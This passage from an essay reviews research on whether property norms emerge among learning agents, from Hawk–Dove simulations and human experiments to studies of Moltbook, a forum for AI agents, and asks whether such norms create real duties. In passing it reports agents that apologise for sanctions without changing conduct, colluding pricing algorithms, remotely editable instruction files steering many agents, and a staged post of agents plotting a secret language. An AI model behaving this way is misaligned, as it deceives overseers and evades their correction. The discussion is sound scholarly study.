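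Biologists have proposed several explanations for the imbalance, each of which adds something to the basic game. Under the reverse rule agents keep moving, which uses up time and energy, and perhaps no agent holds anything long enough to benefit from it, though the rule survives even so in some later models. An owner may also value a territory more than an intruder does because it has already found the best feeding places and come to terms with the neighbours. People, too, tend to value a thing more once they have it. But if owning a thing makes it more valuable or easier to defend, the two rules are no longer equally good, and ownership looks less like a convention to the extent that such advantages explain the imbalance.

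Fabbri and colleagues tested the two rules on people. Pairs of players contested an asset in a Hawk–Dove game. In some treatments, one player started with the asset, having received it as a gift, found it in a treasure hunt or earned it through a laborious task. In others, the players differed only in a colour label, which in theory should work equally well for coordinating. Possession worked better than colour, and it worked best when players had earned it. When one player had possession, pairs coordinated only on the owner's rule, never on the reverse. No police or courts enforced this rule in the laboratory, but participants may have been applying one they had followed since childhood. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which rule people use than of how a population without any idea of property would acquire one.

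### Learners that choose whom to visit

Reinforcement learners don't have this background. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) had such agents learn both how to play the Hawk–Dove game and whom to play it with. In every round, each agent visits another, and host and visitor independently choose Hawk or Dove. A Hawk gets 1 against a Dove and 0 against another Hawk. In one set of runs, a Dove got 0.2 against a Hawk and 0.6 against another Dove.

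Each agent has three sets of weights, for how to act as a host, how to act as a visitor and whom to visit. It usually chooses an option with a probability proportional to its weight, and in 1 percent of cases it chooses at random. It then updates the weights:

new weight = 0.99 × old weight + payoff

An agent's payoff is added only to the weight of the option it chose. In a population of 20, an agent starts with a weight of 1 for each of the 19 others, so it has about a 5 percent chance of visiting any one of them. Suppose it plays Hawk on its first visit and the host plays Dove. The visitor gets 1, which raises its chance of returning to that host to about 10 percent and its chance of playing Hawk on its next visit from 50 to 67 percent. The host gets 0.2, which raises its chance of playing Dove with the next visitor to about 55 percent.

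When agents visited each other at random and both roles had the same payoffs, about half the populations reached the possession rule and half reached the reverse. When agents could learn whom to visit, the reverse rule was by far the most common result, in populations of both 20 and 2,000. Foley and colleagues traced this to how visitors gather. Visitors have little reason to return to a host that fights, but a host that happens to yield attracts more of them. They learn to play Hawk there, which gives the host more practice in yielding, and a few such hosts become hubs. When a hub visits another hub that yields, it learns to play Hawk as a visitor. It then follows the complete reverse rule, which spreads to the rest of the population.

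The population regularly adopted the possession rule only when the payoffs strongly favoured it, for example because playing Hawk was worth much more at home than away. When the advantage was moderate, the population often didn't adopt the rule, even though it would have earned more by doing so.

Hume thought that people hold back from taking others' possessions because they expect others to do the same. These learners have only weights, not expectations, yet they still settle on a rule that one role yields to the other. A host that yields gives up less than an owner normally would, because it stays where it is and receives its next visitor as before. Nobody loses a home or starves. The result is closer to hospitality than to a world in which anyone may seize anyone's house, and Foley and colleagues suggest it may help explain why people so often defer to guests. They think ownership is widespread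 because holding a territory is valuable in itself.

According to *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022), ownership would be a convention when the stakes are low but rarely evolves under those conditions, whereas it evolves readily when the stakes are high but isn't a convention. The paper allows that a conventional norm could start in a non-conventional way. Agents might, for instance, learn to respect possession of things worth defending and then extend the habit to places in a queue.

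### A territory and a beam

In the Hawk–Dove game, all agents fight equally well. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied what happens when only one agent has a weapon. Twelve learners collect apples in a grid world, where apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. An empty spot with more than four apples close to it has a 10 percent chance per step of producing a new one. With one or two apples nearby, the chance is 1 percent. With none, no apple can grow there until the game restarts.

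In the first version, all twelve agents could fire a beam that removed its target from the game for 25 steps. Firing and being hit had no direct effect on points, but both took time away from collecting apples. The agents first became so good at picking apples that they stripped the field about halfway through each game, and collected less than half as much as they had when moving at random. They then learned to shoot each other when few apples were left, and later when apples were more plentiful. With some agents always out of the game, the apples had time to grow back and the total harvest recovered.

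Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to just one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map and drive others out. It left enough apples in its patch for them to grow back and earned more than the others, who exhausted most of the remaining field.

The armed agent controls a territory, but the experiment gives no sign that the others respect its possession. When an agent stays away because it has just been shot, it isn't showing restraint. The arrangement also isn't mutual, since the armed agent had no reason to stay out of places where the others were feeding. Passing the beam to a different agent after training would be a simple test for respect. The others would be responding to possession if they still left the first agent's patch alone, and to the beam if the territory moved with it.

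When every agent was armed, exclusion also affected the distribution of rewards. On maps divided by walls, the first agent to learn to guard a region with a single entrance took most of the rewards for a long time. On one map, where one region was richer than the rest, the others never caught up. The first agent to learn had no such advantage when the regions had several entrances or no walls.

During the California Gold Rush, thousands of miners squatted on federal land with no authority to protect their claims. Kimbrough (2011), in *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement*, reports one economist's view that the miners divided the land roughly as fighting would have divided it. But they also drew up codes, many of which later became part of California's law. These codes let a newcomer take over a claim under certain conditions, such as when its holder had stopped working it. Because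 most of the gold lay in a few rich spots, every miner wanted to be able to move onto claims that others had left idle, and each gained by letting the others do the same.

In Kimbrough's simulation of claims to land, an agent's type determines whether it invades others' land, defends its own and helps enforce other agents' claims. Local agents settle disputes by majority, and successful types spread. Claims were more secure when yields varied little from place to place, and much less secure when the resource was scarce. The effect of scarcity is in tension with the idea that high stakes favour ownership. Scarcity gives owners more reason to defend their land, but it also gives everyone else more reason to invade. Agents rarely enforced other agents' claims, whatever the resource was like.

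### Theft turned into trade

People can also arrive at a rule by talking. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010), Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson put people in a virtual economy where they could produce, specialise and trade, but also take each other's goods at no cost. Participants earned cash for the red and blue items that ended up in their own houses, and could talk in a chat room.

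Property emerged in some groups but not in all. It emerged where people organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded each other that everyone would benefit from avoiding theft, and showed by their actions that they meant it. Giving participants ways to protect their goods made outcomes worse on average, perhaps because people who could lock up their goods had less reason to reach an understanding.

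In a follow-up study, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, Kimbrough (2010) used software agents to predict what people would do. The agents returned good or bad treatment in kind and improved their behaviour by small adjustments. He tuned them until they matched people in an economy where nobody could steal, then ran them in one where anyone could. The prediction failed because people in five of six sessions came up with a new convention, "mutual taking", in which partners took goods from each other as a form of exchange. This gradually crowded out theft. When Kimbrough added the convention to the agents' options, they adopted it too and matched people's behaviour again.

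The software agents could thus learn a property convention but not invent it. The Hawk–Dove models have the same limit. They show which of the rules written into them will win, but not whether agents would have thought of others. People showed similar inventiveness in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018). Many of the participants began by trying to take resources from others, who could resist, though resisting left both sides worse off. Over time these participants shifted to giving voluntarily and receiving in return, which the instructions hadn't suggested.

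According to the blog post *Social norms are necessary but not sufficient*, the instructions in the experiments with red and blue items contained no loaded words such as "stealing", but participants used that word for what others did to them. They already had the concept of property when they began building a new practice, so the experiments don't test Hume's claim that the practice comes before the concept.

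These findings also don't show that law is unnecessary, since people who can chat for an hour have an advantage over strangers. Fabbri et al. (2024) ran an experiment in rural Benin in which participants could take from someone else, ten years after a programme had introduced formal property rights there at random. The formal rights had made people more respectful of strangers' property, and this effect didn't depend on enforcement.

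### Claims and habits of yielding

Fabbri and colleagues draw the lawyers' distinction between possession, which is a relation between someone and a thing, and property, which is a relation between people with regard to that thing. In Hohfeld's scheme, property is a bundle of claims, liberties, powers and immunities.

The possession rule reproduces part of this. When A takes a free processor, other agents begin to keep off it, as if A had used a power to place them under a duty. But A has no equivalent of the immunity it had under the company's rule about files. If A's job pauses for a moment and B seizes the processor, B is now in possession, so the rule requires A to yield to B.

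The intruder also keeps off for the wrong kind of reason. It yields because fighting would earn −1 and yielding earns 0, much as it would avoid a hot stove. In the network model, a host yields because it gets 0.2 that way and nothing by fighting back. Both are habits of yielding, and neither is better evidence of a claim than the other. An observer who credits owners with a right because intruders back off should therefore also credit the visitors in Foley and colleagues' model with a right to what their hosts have. The agent with the beam has even less basis for a claim. It is at liberty to collect apples and can stop others from doing so, but that ability doesn't give it a claim.

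People's restraint doesn't depend entirely on what the owner might do. Fabbri and colleagues cite experiments in which one person may take money from another who cannot respond, yet takers still hold back to some extent. In *Thou shalt not steal*, Faillo, Rizzolli and Tontrup regard such non-interference as the key to a working institution of property. This restraint is a better sign of a duty than anything the simulated agents do, though it doesn't show whom the duty is owed to.

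In *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice*, Hume lists three laws on which the peace of society depends, which are the stability of possession, its transfer by consent and the keeping of promises. Respect for possession supplies only the first. Yee adds a form of the second with a strategy called Trader, which respects possession but also buys and sells when it meets another Trader. If the owner values a thing at 2 and the intruder values it at 6, a sale at 4 leaves each of them 2 better off. When fighting is costly enough, Traders displace Possessors, which respect possession but don't trade. Because the model includes buying and selling from the start, it shows that transfer would last once agents had it, but not that they would discover it.

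Mutual taking comes closest to a claim with a matching duty. Theft and exchange both involve removing an item from someone's house, and they differ in whether the holder has agreed. A person who lets a partner take two red items, but objects if he takes a third, releases him from the duty not to take the first two and holds him to the duty not to take the third. On the control theory, that makes her the person he owes the duty to. The software agents that adopted mutual taking could retaliate against a partner that took too much, but they had no way to object or to release it from a duty.

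Complaint is also missing from the simulations. In a live demonstration described in Chapman University's *Steal or trade* (2010), students cajoled and chastised each other in a public chat until they played fair. Someone who chastises another for taking a thing treats the taking as a wrong, whereas an owner that fights back may only be trying to keep what it has. Wilson (2018) argues in *The Meaning of Property in Things* that property is a uniquely human custom that embodies the claim "This is mine!" Language-model agents can easily produce that sentence and accuse each other of stealing, but an agent that does so may still take what another agent has.

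## Whether agents that state norms also keep them

If B writes in the shared folder that no agent should start a job while another agent's file is there, it has professed a norm. If B also rebukes a third agent, C, for crashing A's job, it has enforced the norm in words. B complies with the norm only if it also waits while another agent's file is there. An agent might comply without ever mentioning the norm, or repeatedly rebuke C for crashing A's job and still crash A's job itself.

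Anagnou and Salge warn that a language-model agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before. If a harsher sanction changes only the apology, the sanction doesn't affect anything the agent has a stake in. In the laboratory studies of punishment, the program recorded every move, so researchers could compare words with actions. That comparison is harder on an open network where agents mostly exchange text.

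### A forum for agents

The largest such network is Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. It is a forum modelled on Reddit, with topic communities called submolts, and only AI agents may post, comment or vote. Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how an agent takes part in Moltbook. The agent's owner installs an instruction file, skill.md, and the agent then adds Moltbook to its recurring tasks. Every 30 minutes it downloads another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows the steps, such as checking the feed, commenting and perhaps writing a post. A third file, rules.md, sets limits. Anyone who edits these files can therefore change what a very large number of agents do.

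People also steer individual agents, and some have posed as agents. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people exploiting security holes staged some of Moltbook's most viral moments, including one in which an agent appeared to be rallying others to develop a secret language. Ning Li used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity, and found that people had started many of the viral episodes.

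Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and the team was to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The site is still running, but most of the research covers the weeks before the sale.

### Warnings about risky instructions

Moltbook agents often give each other instructions, which can be dangerous when the agent reading them can run commands on its owner's computer. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They scored each post by counting cues such as "run", "must" and "how to" and dividing the count by the post's length. They classed the 7,173 posts (18.4 percent) that scored above zero as action-inducing. They also sorted the comments by keyword, treating "good idea" as a sign of endorsement and "unsafe" or "don't do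 this" as signs of norm enforcement.

Most comments were neither endorsements nor warnings, and endorsements outnumbered warnings. But warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts. Hostile replies to either kind of post were rare. Manik and Wang see this pattern as an early form of social regulation.

The keywords are too crude to support strong conclusions. "Use" is one of the cues, so "I use a notebook" counts as action-inducing, just like an instruction to delete a system folder. Posts about running software also tend to draw replies that mention risk, whether or not anyone is enforcing a norm. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out the instructions, so even if every warning was genuine, they can't tell whether one ever stopped an agent.

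### Complaints about a flood of tokens

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for norms specific to particular communities, using about a million posts and three million comments by 148,335 agents. They took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts and grouped posts with similar meanings within each community. They then used a language model to classify whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. The model classified 406 of the 861 groups as following one, and 130 communities had at least one such group.

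The model's answers were checked against posts from mbc-20, a system for creating and trading tokens through posts that contain a fixed code. The model's descriptions of these groups matched the code almost perfectly. This shows that the model can recognise a template, but not that a community reacts to agents that depart from it. An agent probably uses the mbc-20 code because a post without it creates no token, in which case nobody needs to enforce the pattern. The groups are therefore regularities, and only some of them may be norms.

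The mbc-20 posts also provoked complaints. On February 9, agents published 356,389 of them, 96 percent of all posts that day. Feng and colleagues examined 160 communities whose descriptions didn't mention token trading, and found mbc-20 posts in 47 of them. They also found 886 posts discussing the practice and classed 305 as complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 affected communities that discussed the practice, and in 30 of the 60 unaffected communities that discussed it.

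These complaints are better evidence of verbal enforcement than the keyword counts, because they concern a specific practice. But they were posts to the whole community, so the agents creating tokens may never have seen them. They were also rare. The dataset contains almost 600,000 mbc-20 posts, about 2,000 for each complaint, though Feng and colleagues did not count complaints in comments.

### Agents that hardly ever downvote

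Zerhoudi and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days, and found "no evidence of agents enforcing community norms". They compared the agents with published figures for people:

| Measure | Moltbook | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Threads in which the original author comments | 8.6% | 30–40% (Reddit) |
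| Interactions that go both ways | 3.3% | 30–60% (online communities) |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% (Reddit) |

The differences are large enough to be meaningful, even though the human figures come from other studies with their own methods. Agents hardly used downvotes, the easiest penalty available on the site. An automatic classifier identified the ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content. Together they had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

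The two studies are compatible because Feng and colleagues counted complaints, while Zerhoudi and colleagues mainly counted votes and replies. Some agents complained about spam, but very few used the button that would have penalised it.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether communities have their own character, but their findings may both hold. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5 percent of the 863 communities with enough posts covered nearly every topic, and that the chess community discussed everything except chess. A community that covers nearly every topic can still meet Feng and colleagues' standard if it has a single recurring type of post.

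Other similarities to human networks don't show whether agents keep the norms they state. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that activity and popularity on Moltbook are about as unevenly distributed as in human communities, and that attention to posts fades in a similar way. These patterns concern where attention goes, and they could arise whether or not agents penalise rule-breaking.

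### What the instruction files explain

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to identify six changes. They compared the agents' behaviour in the week before each change with their behaviour in the week after, or in only the four days after for the last change.

| Date (2026) | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
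| February 5 | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| February 8 | New agents limited to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| February 14 | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 a day to 4,167 |
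| February 25 | Puzzle before each post, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts per day rose from 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About March 1 | New checklist, with steps for answering replies and upvoting, and a rule against posting just because time has passed | Posts per day fell from 33,868 to 17,616 |

They conclude that agents change their behaviour at once when given hard limits, but ignore general guidance until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. Their figures support this less firmly than their conclusion suggests.

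After the limits of February 8, new agents still averaged 3.6 posts on their first day, but their average number of comments fell from about 29 to 0.4. A limit of 20 comments can't explain such a large drop. The flood of tokens came the next day, and the number of new agents almost tripled, so many newcomers probably came to create tokens and never commented.

The ban on promoting cryptocurrency is the closest these studies come to testing whether agents comply with a written norm. Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83 percent in the first week, but other posts fell by about 79 percent, so the ban explains little of the drop. Cryptocurrency's share of posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. It was down to 15.1 percent in the week before February 25, then rose to 53.1 percent in the week after. Either many agents had read the ban and ignored it, or the accounts creating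 tokens were simple scripts that never read it.

The explicit steps added in March also had little effect at first. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, and authors returned to their own threads no more often than before. Four days may have been too short for a change to show.

The files still explain much of what the agents did. For example, every sample post in them used the main community, which received 63 percent of all posts, though much of that share was automated token posts. Until March, the checklist also had no step for going back to read replies, so the agents' silence in their own threads is weak evidence of how they would behave under other instructions.

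### After the complaint

To show that a complaint changed an agent's behaviour, a researcher would need to know that the agent had read it, what the agent did next, and what similar agents that hadn't read it did. The comparison matters because agents may start creating fewer tokens even when nobody objects. The 30-minute schedule makes this comparison possible. If a complaint appears at noon, an agent that checks the feed at 12:01 may see it, while one that checked at 11:59 won't see it until 12:29. If the first agent creates fewer tokens than the second before 12:29, and the same difference appears across many such pairs, the complaints probably caused it.

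None of these studies made such a comparison, but Feng and colleagues examined how agents behaved after praise. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share averaged about 60 percent for the agents with the most karma, the site's measure of popularity, and about 35 percent for less popular agents. They infer that upvotes encourage agents to post more.

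But much of this pattern could arise if agents ignored upvotes entirely. If an agent writes n posts and each is equally likely to be the most upvoted, the expected share that comes after it is

(n − 1) / 2n

The share expected by chance is 33 percent for an agent with three posts and 49.5 percent for one with a hundred, so agents that post less will have lower shares on average. The 60 percent is above chance, but earlier posts have also had longer to collect votes.

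*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) comes closest to measuring an effect on later behaviour, and it found none. Agents did not adapt the content of their posts to the community's feedback, and those that interacted directly did not become more alike in what they wrote. The most active agents changed least. These results count against the idea that Moltbook agents learn from each other's reactions, but they don't test compliance, because an agent could stop breaking a rule and still write about the same subjects.

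Complaints are also likely to have little effect for practical reasons. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook agents keep no memory from one session to the next, so an agent might not remember a rebuke on its next visit. Most agents that started a thread never commented in it, and may not have read the replies. Many agents also didn't stay long enough to change. Of those that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 percent had stopped by the last two days of the study.

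### Three places a norm can come from

Even a complaint that worked would not show where the norm came from. The agents might have formed it by reacting to each other, copied it from human writing, or found it in their instructions.

Complaints about spam are common on human forums, so the agents' complaints may be an emulated regularity in Anagnou and Salge's sense. The warnings that Manik and Wang counted may similarly come from training, since developers train models to caution people about unsafe commands. The agents that gave these warnings may also have been following the advice in Moltbook's files to correct posts that were wrong.

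Dates can rule out some of these explanations. The ban on promoting cryptocurrency entered the files on February 14, so agents that complained in the days just after the flood of February 9 can't have been repeating it. They could still have been repeating what people say on human forums. A rule that differs between communities whose agents have the same models and instructions would be better evidence that interaction formed a norm. The differences that Feng and colleagues found don't meet this standard, because the communities had different names and descriptions, which alone could prompt different posts.

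### Replaying the logs

Anagnou and Salge propose an experiment that would apply their maintenance test to a system already in use. Researchers would use the system's logs to reconstruct it as it was at some moment, then run it forward again with the channels of sanction cut.

For Moltbook, researchers could restore the agents as they were on the day after the flood and run several copies of the site from there. They would leave some copies unchanged, to check that the replay resembles what happened and to measure how much it varies by chance. In others, they would hide votes and critical replies from the agents. If tokens then spread further than in the unchanged copies, the reactions had been holding them back. If tokens spread equally far, something else explains the agents' conduct, such as their training, their instructions or a habit that earlier sanctions had formed. Removing a line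 from the instruction files in further copies would test whether that line was responsible.

Observation can't separate these causes, because training, instructions and neighbours' reactions all influenced every agent on the real site at once. A log of agents that complain about spam and don't post any would look the same whether the complaints or their training kept them from posting it.

The public records of Moltbook are not complete enough for a faithful replay. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the dataset that Manik and Wang used. This version holds 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments from 78 days, but it includes at least one comment for only 23.8 percent of the posts listed as having any. Gautam and colleagues estimate that it captured fewer than a tenth of the posts made on the day of the flood. It also lacks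 the agents' private instructions and any record of what they did on their owners' computers. Anyone running a replay would have to guess at the missing material and at what the owners would have done.

A company that runs its own agents could save what it needs to replay their interactions. Suppose B usually keeps off the processor while A's file is there, and A sends B a complaint whenever B uses it anyway. The company could restore both agents from a saved copy and rerun them with the complaints blocked. If B then crashed A's jobs more often, the complaints had been reducing the crashes. But a complaint also alerts B to a file it may have overlooked. The company would need another run, in which B receives a neutral notice that A's file is there, to find out whether B was responding to the rebuke or only to the reminder.

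## Whether a norm that agents follow gives them real rights and duties

Suppose the company's replays show that A's rebukes, and not only the reminders they contain, keep B off the processor. Other agents in the company treat each other the same way and plan their jobs around each other's files. An observer might now say that B owes it to A to keep off. The argument from emergence reaches that conclusion in three steps:

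1. In this group, a rule is general, expected and enforced.
2. A rule that is general, expected and enforced in a group gives the group's members duties.
3. So the members have duties, and those whom the rule protects have rights.

The argument doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds, and it treats software and people alike. If Hume was right, human property began with habits of restraint that people found useful, so it may seem arbitrary to find rights among people but not among software agents.

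### Two meanings of "expected"

The first premise is true of some groups at most. The pricing algorithms kept prices high and punished price cuts, but Moltbook agents rarely used the votes that would have penalised the token spam they complained about.

Even where a rule is general and enforced, expecting others to follow it can mean predicting that they will or demanding that they do. A commuter may expect her train to be late and still expect the railway to run it on time. The pricing algorithms and Vinitsky's classifiers only make predictions. Oldenburg and Tan's agents come closer to making demands, because they can treat a stolen apple as a breach of a rule that still holds, not just as a failed prediction.

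The argument works only if "expected" has the same meaning in both premises. The second premise sounds plausible because people who share a rule demand that others keep it. Evidence that agents predict each other's behaviour doesn't show that they make any such demand.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that moral writers move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how they got there. Even a complete description of a group contains no "ought", so no duty follows from it without a further premise that supplies one. The second premise of the argument from emergence does this. On Hume's view, that premise needs a defence, and we can't defend it by counting the agents that conform or punish.

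If every general, expected and enforced rule created duties, some very bad rules would create them too. Two colluding pricing algorithms would owe each other a duty to overcharge customers. Where language-model agents penalised those who punished cheating, agents would have had a duty not to punish cheats.

A rule can also subordinate a minority. Suppose that 20 of 100 agents carry a mark, and that a marked agent always yields the processor to an unmarked one. Between two agents of the same kind, whichever has the processor keeps it. With the earlier Hawk–Dove payoffs, a marked agent facing an unmarked one gets 0 by yielding and −1 on average by fighting back. The unmarked agent gets 4 by insisting and would get only 2 by backing off. No agent gains by changing alone, so the rule is as stable as respect for possession. Yet few people would accept that someone in the marked agents' position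 does wrong by resisting. Valentini (2024) makes the same point in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* with the example of a slave society, whose members publicly accept the rules of slavery without making them morally valid.

A defender of the argument could say that the marked agents have a duty under the group's rule, much as a card player has to follow suit. That is true, but it only restates the first premise and gives nobody a reason to comply. The defender could instead exclude bad rules from the second premise, but that would require a standard for telling good rules from bad ones, and a group's enforcement of a rule doesn't provide one.

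### A standard that the designers supplied

Engineers who want learning agents to develop good norms face the same difficulty. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) warn that agents may perpetuate unethical norms if they learn from existing behaviour. Their program uses the common 90 percent threshold for a norm, which both hoarding and sharing could reach. They therefore gave their agents the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which favours making the worst-off member as well off as possible.

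In one of their simulations, four agents each have a plot in a community garden, and some plots grow more berries than others. An agent can harvest only its own plot, but it can throw berries to the others. The program calculates each agent's well-being from its health and the berries it carries. After each action, the agent gets a bonus of 0.4 if the group's lowest well-being rose, and loses 0.4 if it could have raised that value but did something else.

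Woodgate and colleagues also cut fairness-guided agents' reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8, so that these agents would not simply earn more. An ordinary learner with a spare berry gets 1 for eating it and 0.5 for throwing it to a neighbour who is worst off. In the same position, a fairness-guided learner gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing, if the throw would raise the lowest well-being.

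The fairness-guided agents used sharing norms more often. One of these told a healthy agent with some berries to throw one when a neighbour was doing badly. The averages over 2,000 runs were as follows:

| | Ordinary learners | Fairness-guided learners |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is complete equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being of any agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
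| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |

The differences in well-being were statistically significant, but the difference in the fewest berries eaten was not.

The experiment shows that designers can steer which norms emerge. It doesn't show that the agents discovered what a good norm is, because the designers chose maximin and wrote it into the rewards. If they had reversed the signs of the bonus and the penalty, the same learning method would presumably have taught agents to keep the worst-off agent badly off, and the resulting behavior could still have passed the 90 percent threshold.

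The agents also could not have decided whether maximin was the right principle. Suppose one norm gives four agents 10 points each, while another gives one agent 8 points and the other three 20 each. The first is better by maximin, but the second has the higher total. Both measures improved in the garden, so the results don't bear on such a conflict. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that principles can conflict and that applying one can have unintuitive results.

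People also get their moral standards from others, so coming from outside doesn't disqualify a standard. But a standard isn't correct just because the designers chose it or the group accepts it, and this is what matters for the argument. Some philosophers think social rules can still create duties, and have tried to explain how.

### Using a rule to criticise

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a group has a rule, and not just a habit, when enough of its members take what he called the internal point of view. They treat a pattern of behaviour as a standard for themselves and others. According to Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, someone who takes this view of a rule:

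- intends to conform to it;
- criticises others who don't;
- doesn't criticise them for criticising; and
- uses words such as "ought" and "wrong" to do so.

Hart contrasted this attitude with that of the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only to avoid its penalties. But accepting a rule doesn't require moral approval of it. A judge might apply the law merely to collect her salary. Hart's account might therefore extend to software, since a motive that designers instilled could be as good as any other.

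Different experiments have produced different parts of this attitude. Köster's and Vinitsky's agents penalise others but, like the bad man, comply only to avoid penalties themselves. Oldenburg and Tan's agents conform without threats but never criticise anyone. Moltbook agents criticise in the right words, but the records don't show whether they keep the rules they state. The agents that penalised punishers lacked the part of the attitude that concerns criticism of critics, at least for a norm against cheating.

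A language-model agent with memory could combine all four parts. Good evidence would be an agent criticising itself for a breach nobody else had noticed. For example, B might find in its logs that it had crashed A's job, tell A that it had been wrong to do so, and check the folder from then on. The change in conduct would be stronger evidence than the confession, because a language model can confess without changing what it does.

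Even an agent that met Hart's conditions might not have a real duty. *Social Rules and Legal Theory* (Dworkin, 1972) compares a sociologist with a churchgoer. A sociologist who reports that a community has a rule against hats in church means that its members think they have a duty, while a churchgoer who invokes the rule means that they do have one. Hart answered that both refer to the same social rule, and that the churchgoer also shows that he accepts it. Dworkin replied that people assert duties even where no social rule exists. For example, a vegetarian who says that nobody has the right to kill animals for food knows that most people disagree and is criticizing them for it.

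Dworkin also pointed out that people who share a practice disagree about what it requires, for instance whether baby boys must take off their bonnets in church. Agents could have a similar dispute if one of them crashed and left its file in the folder. Some of the remaining agents might keep off the processor while an equal number ignored the file, with each group criticising the other. The agents would then have no common behaviour towards abandoned files that could constitute a rule about them, yet both sides would claim that the rule supports them.

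On Dworkin's view, a practice can help to justify a duty without constituting it. The custom of removing hats matters because people come to expect it and can give offence by ignoring it. A pointless or immoral practice creates no duty, however many people accept it. Hart's account may explain when a group of agents has a rule, but Dworkin would require a further explanation of why the rule binds them.

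### Duties to those who rely on the practice

Conventionalists about a duty hold that it is real even though it depends on a social practice. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) bases such duties on what participants owe their fellow cooperators rather than on the happiness the practice produces. On this view, B would have to respect A's file because B benefits when others respect B's files and should do its part.

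A common objection is that this gives the wrong reason. Nieswandt (2019), in *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?*, describes the objection as holding that the reason not to break a promise to you should lie in the damage to you, not to the practice or to everyone who takes part in it. She thinks that a genuinely conventionalist theory can avoid the objection, and Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, also defends conventionalism against it. *Conventionalism and Legitimate Expectations* concedes that the dominant theories can explain why stealing is wrong but cannot explain why you have a claim on me that I don't steal from you. It bases that claim on what people may legitimately expect under morally justified rules.

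Philosophers who write about promises distinguish expectation from reliance, which is acting on an expectation, and *The value of a promise* (1992) discusses a theory based on each. Agent A has an expectation if it predicts that agent B will keep off. It relies on B if it then starts a long job that it would otherwise have split into short ones. Foley's learners have no expectations that another agent could disappoint. Some language-model agents seem capable of both expectation and reliance, since their choices in the naming game looked like predictions of what their partners would do.

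Relying on others' behavior does not by itself give an agent a claim against them. A burglar may rely on a family's habit of leaving the back door unlocked, but the family does him no wrong by locking it. The expectation has to be legitimate, which rules out the expectations of price-fixers and of the unmarked agents. Disappointing it must also matter to someone. If B crashes A's job, that can matter to the person who wanted the result, who loses an hour. It matters to A only if A also has something to lose.

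In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini objects that principles about harm, expectations or free-riding explain only why duties often accompany norms, not how a norm could bind people because it is their norm. She gives the example of a family that uses your barbecue set while you are away from your tent and puts everything back in order before you return. You never notice, and nobody is worse off, but the family seems to have wronged you.

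She explains this by arguing that people should respect each other's commitments, and that norms consist partly of such commitments. The duty holds only if the commitments are authentic, morally permissible and not too burdensome to respect, and stronger reasons can still override it. Under these conditions, the rule about marked agents creates no duty, though other norms can still have moral force.

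For Valentini, a commitment is a robust intention. People whose support for queueing vanished whenever they were last in line would not be committed to it. Oldenburg and Tan's agents keep a rule until breaking it would gain them more than the built-in penalty takes away, so their support is robust only up to that point. Authenticity is a harder condition to meet. Valentini prefers a version on which people's commitments are authentic if they wouldn't feel alienated from them on reflection. A simple reinforcement learner can't reflect on its rules. A language-model agent can write a reflection endorsing a rule, but if the rule came from its prompt, a different prompt might lead it to reject the same rule just as fluently.

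### Moral talk as a sanction

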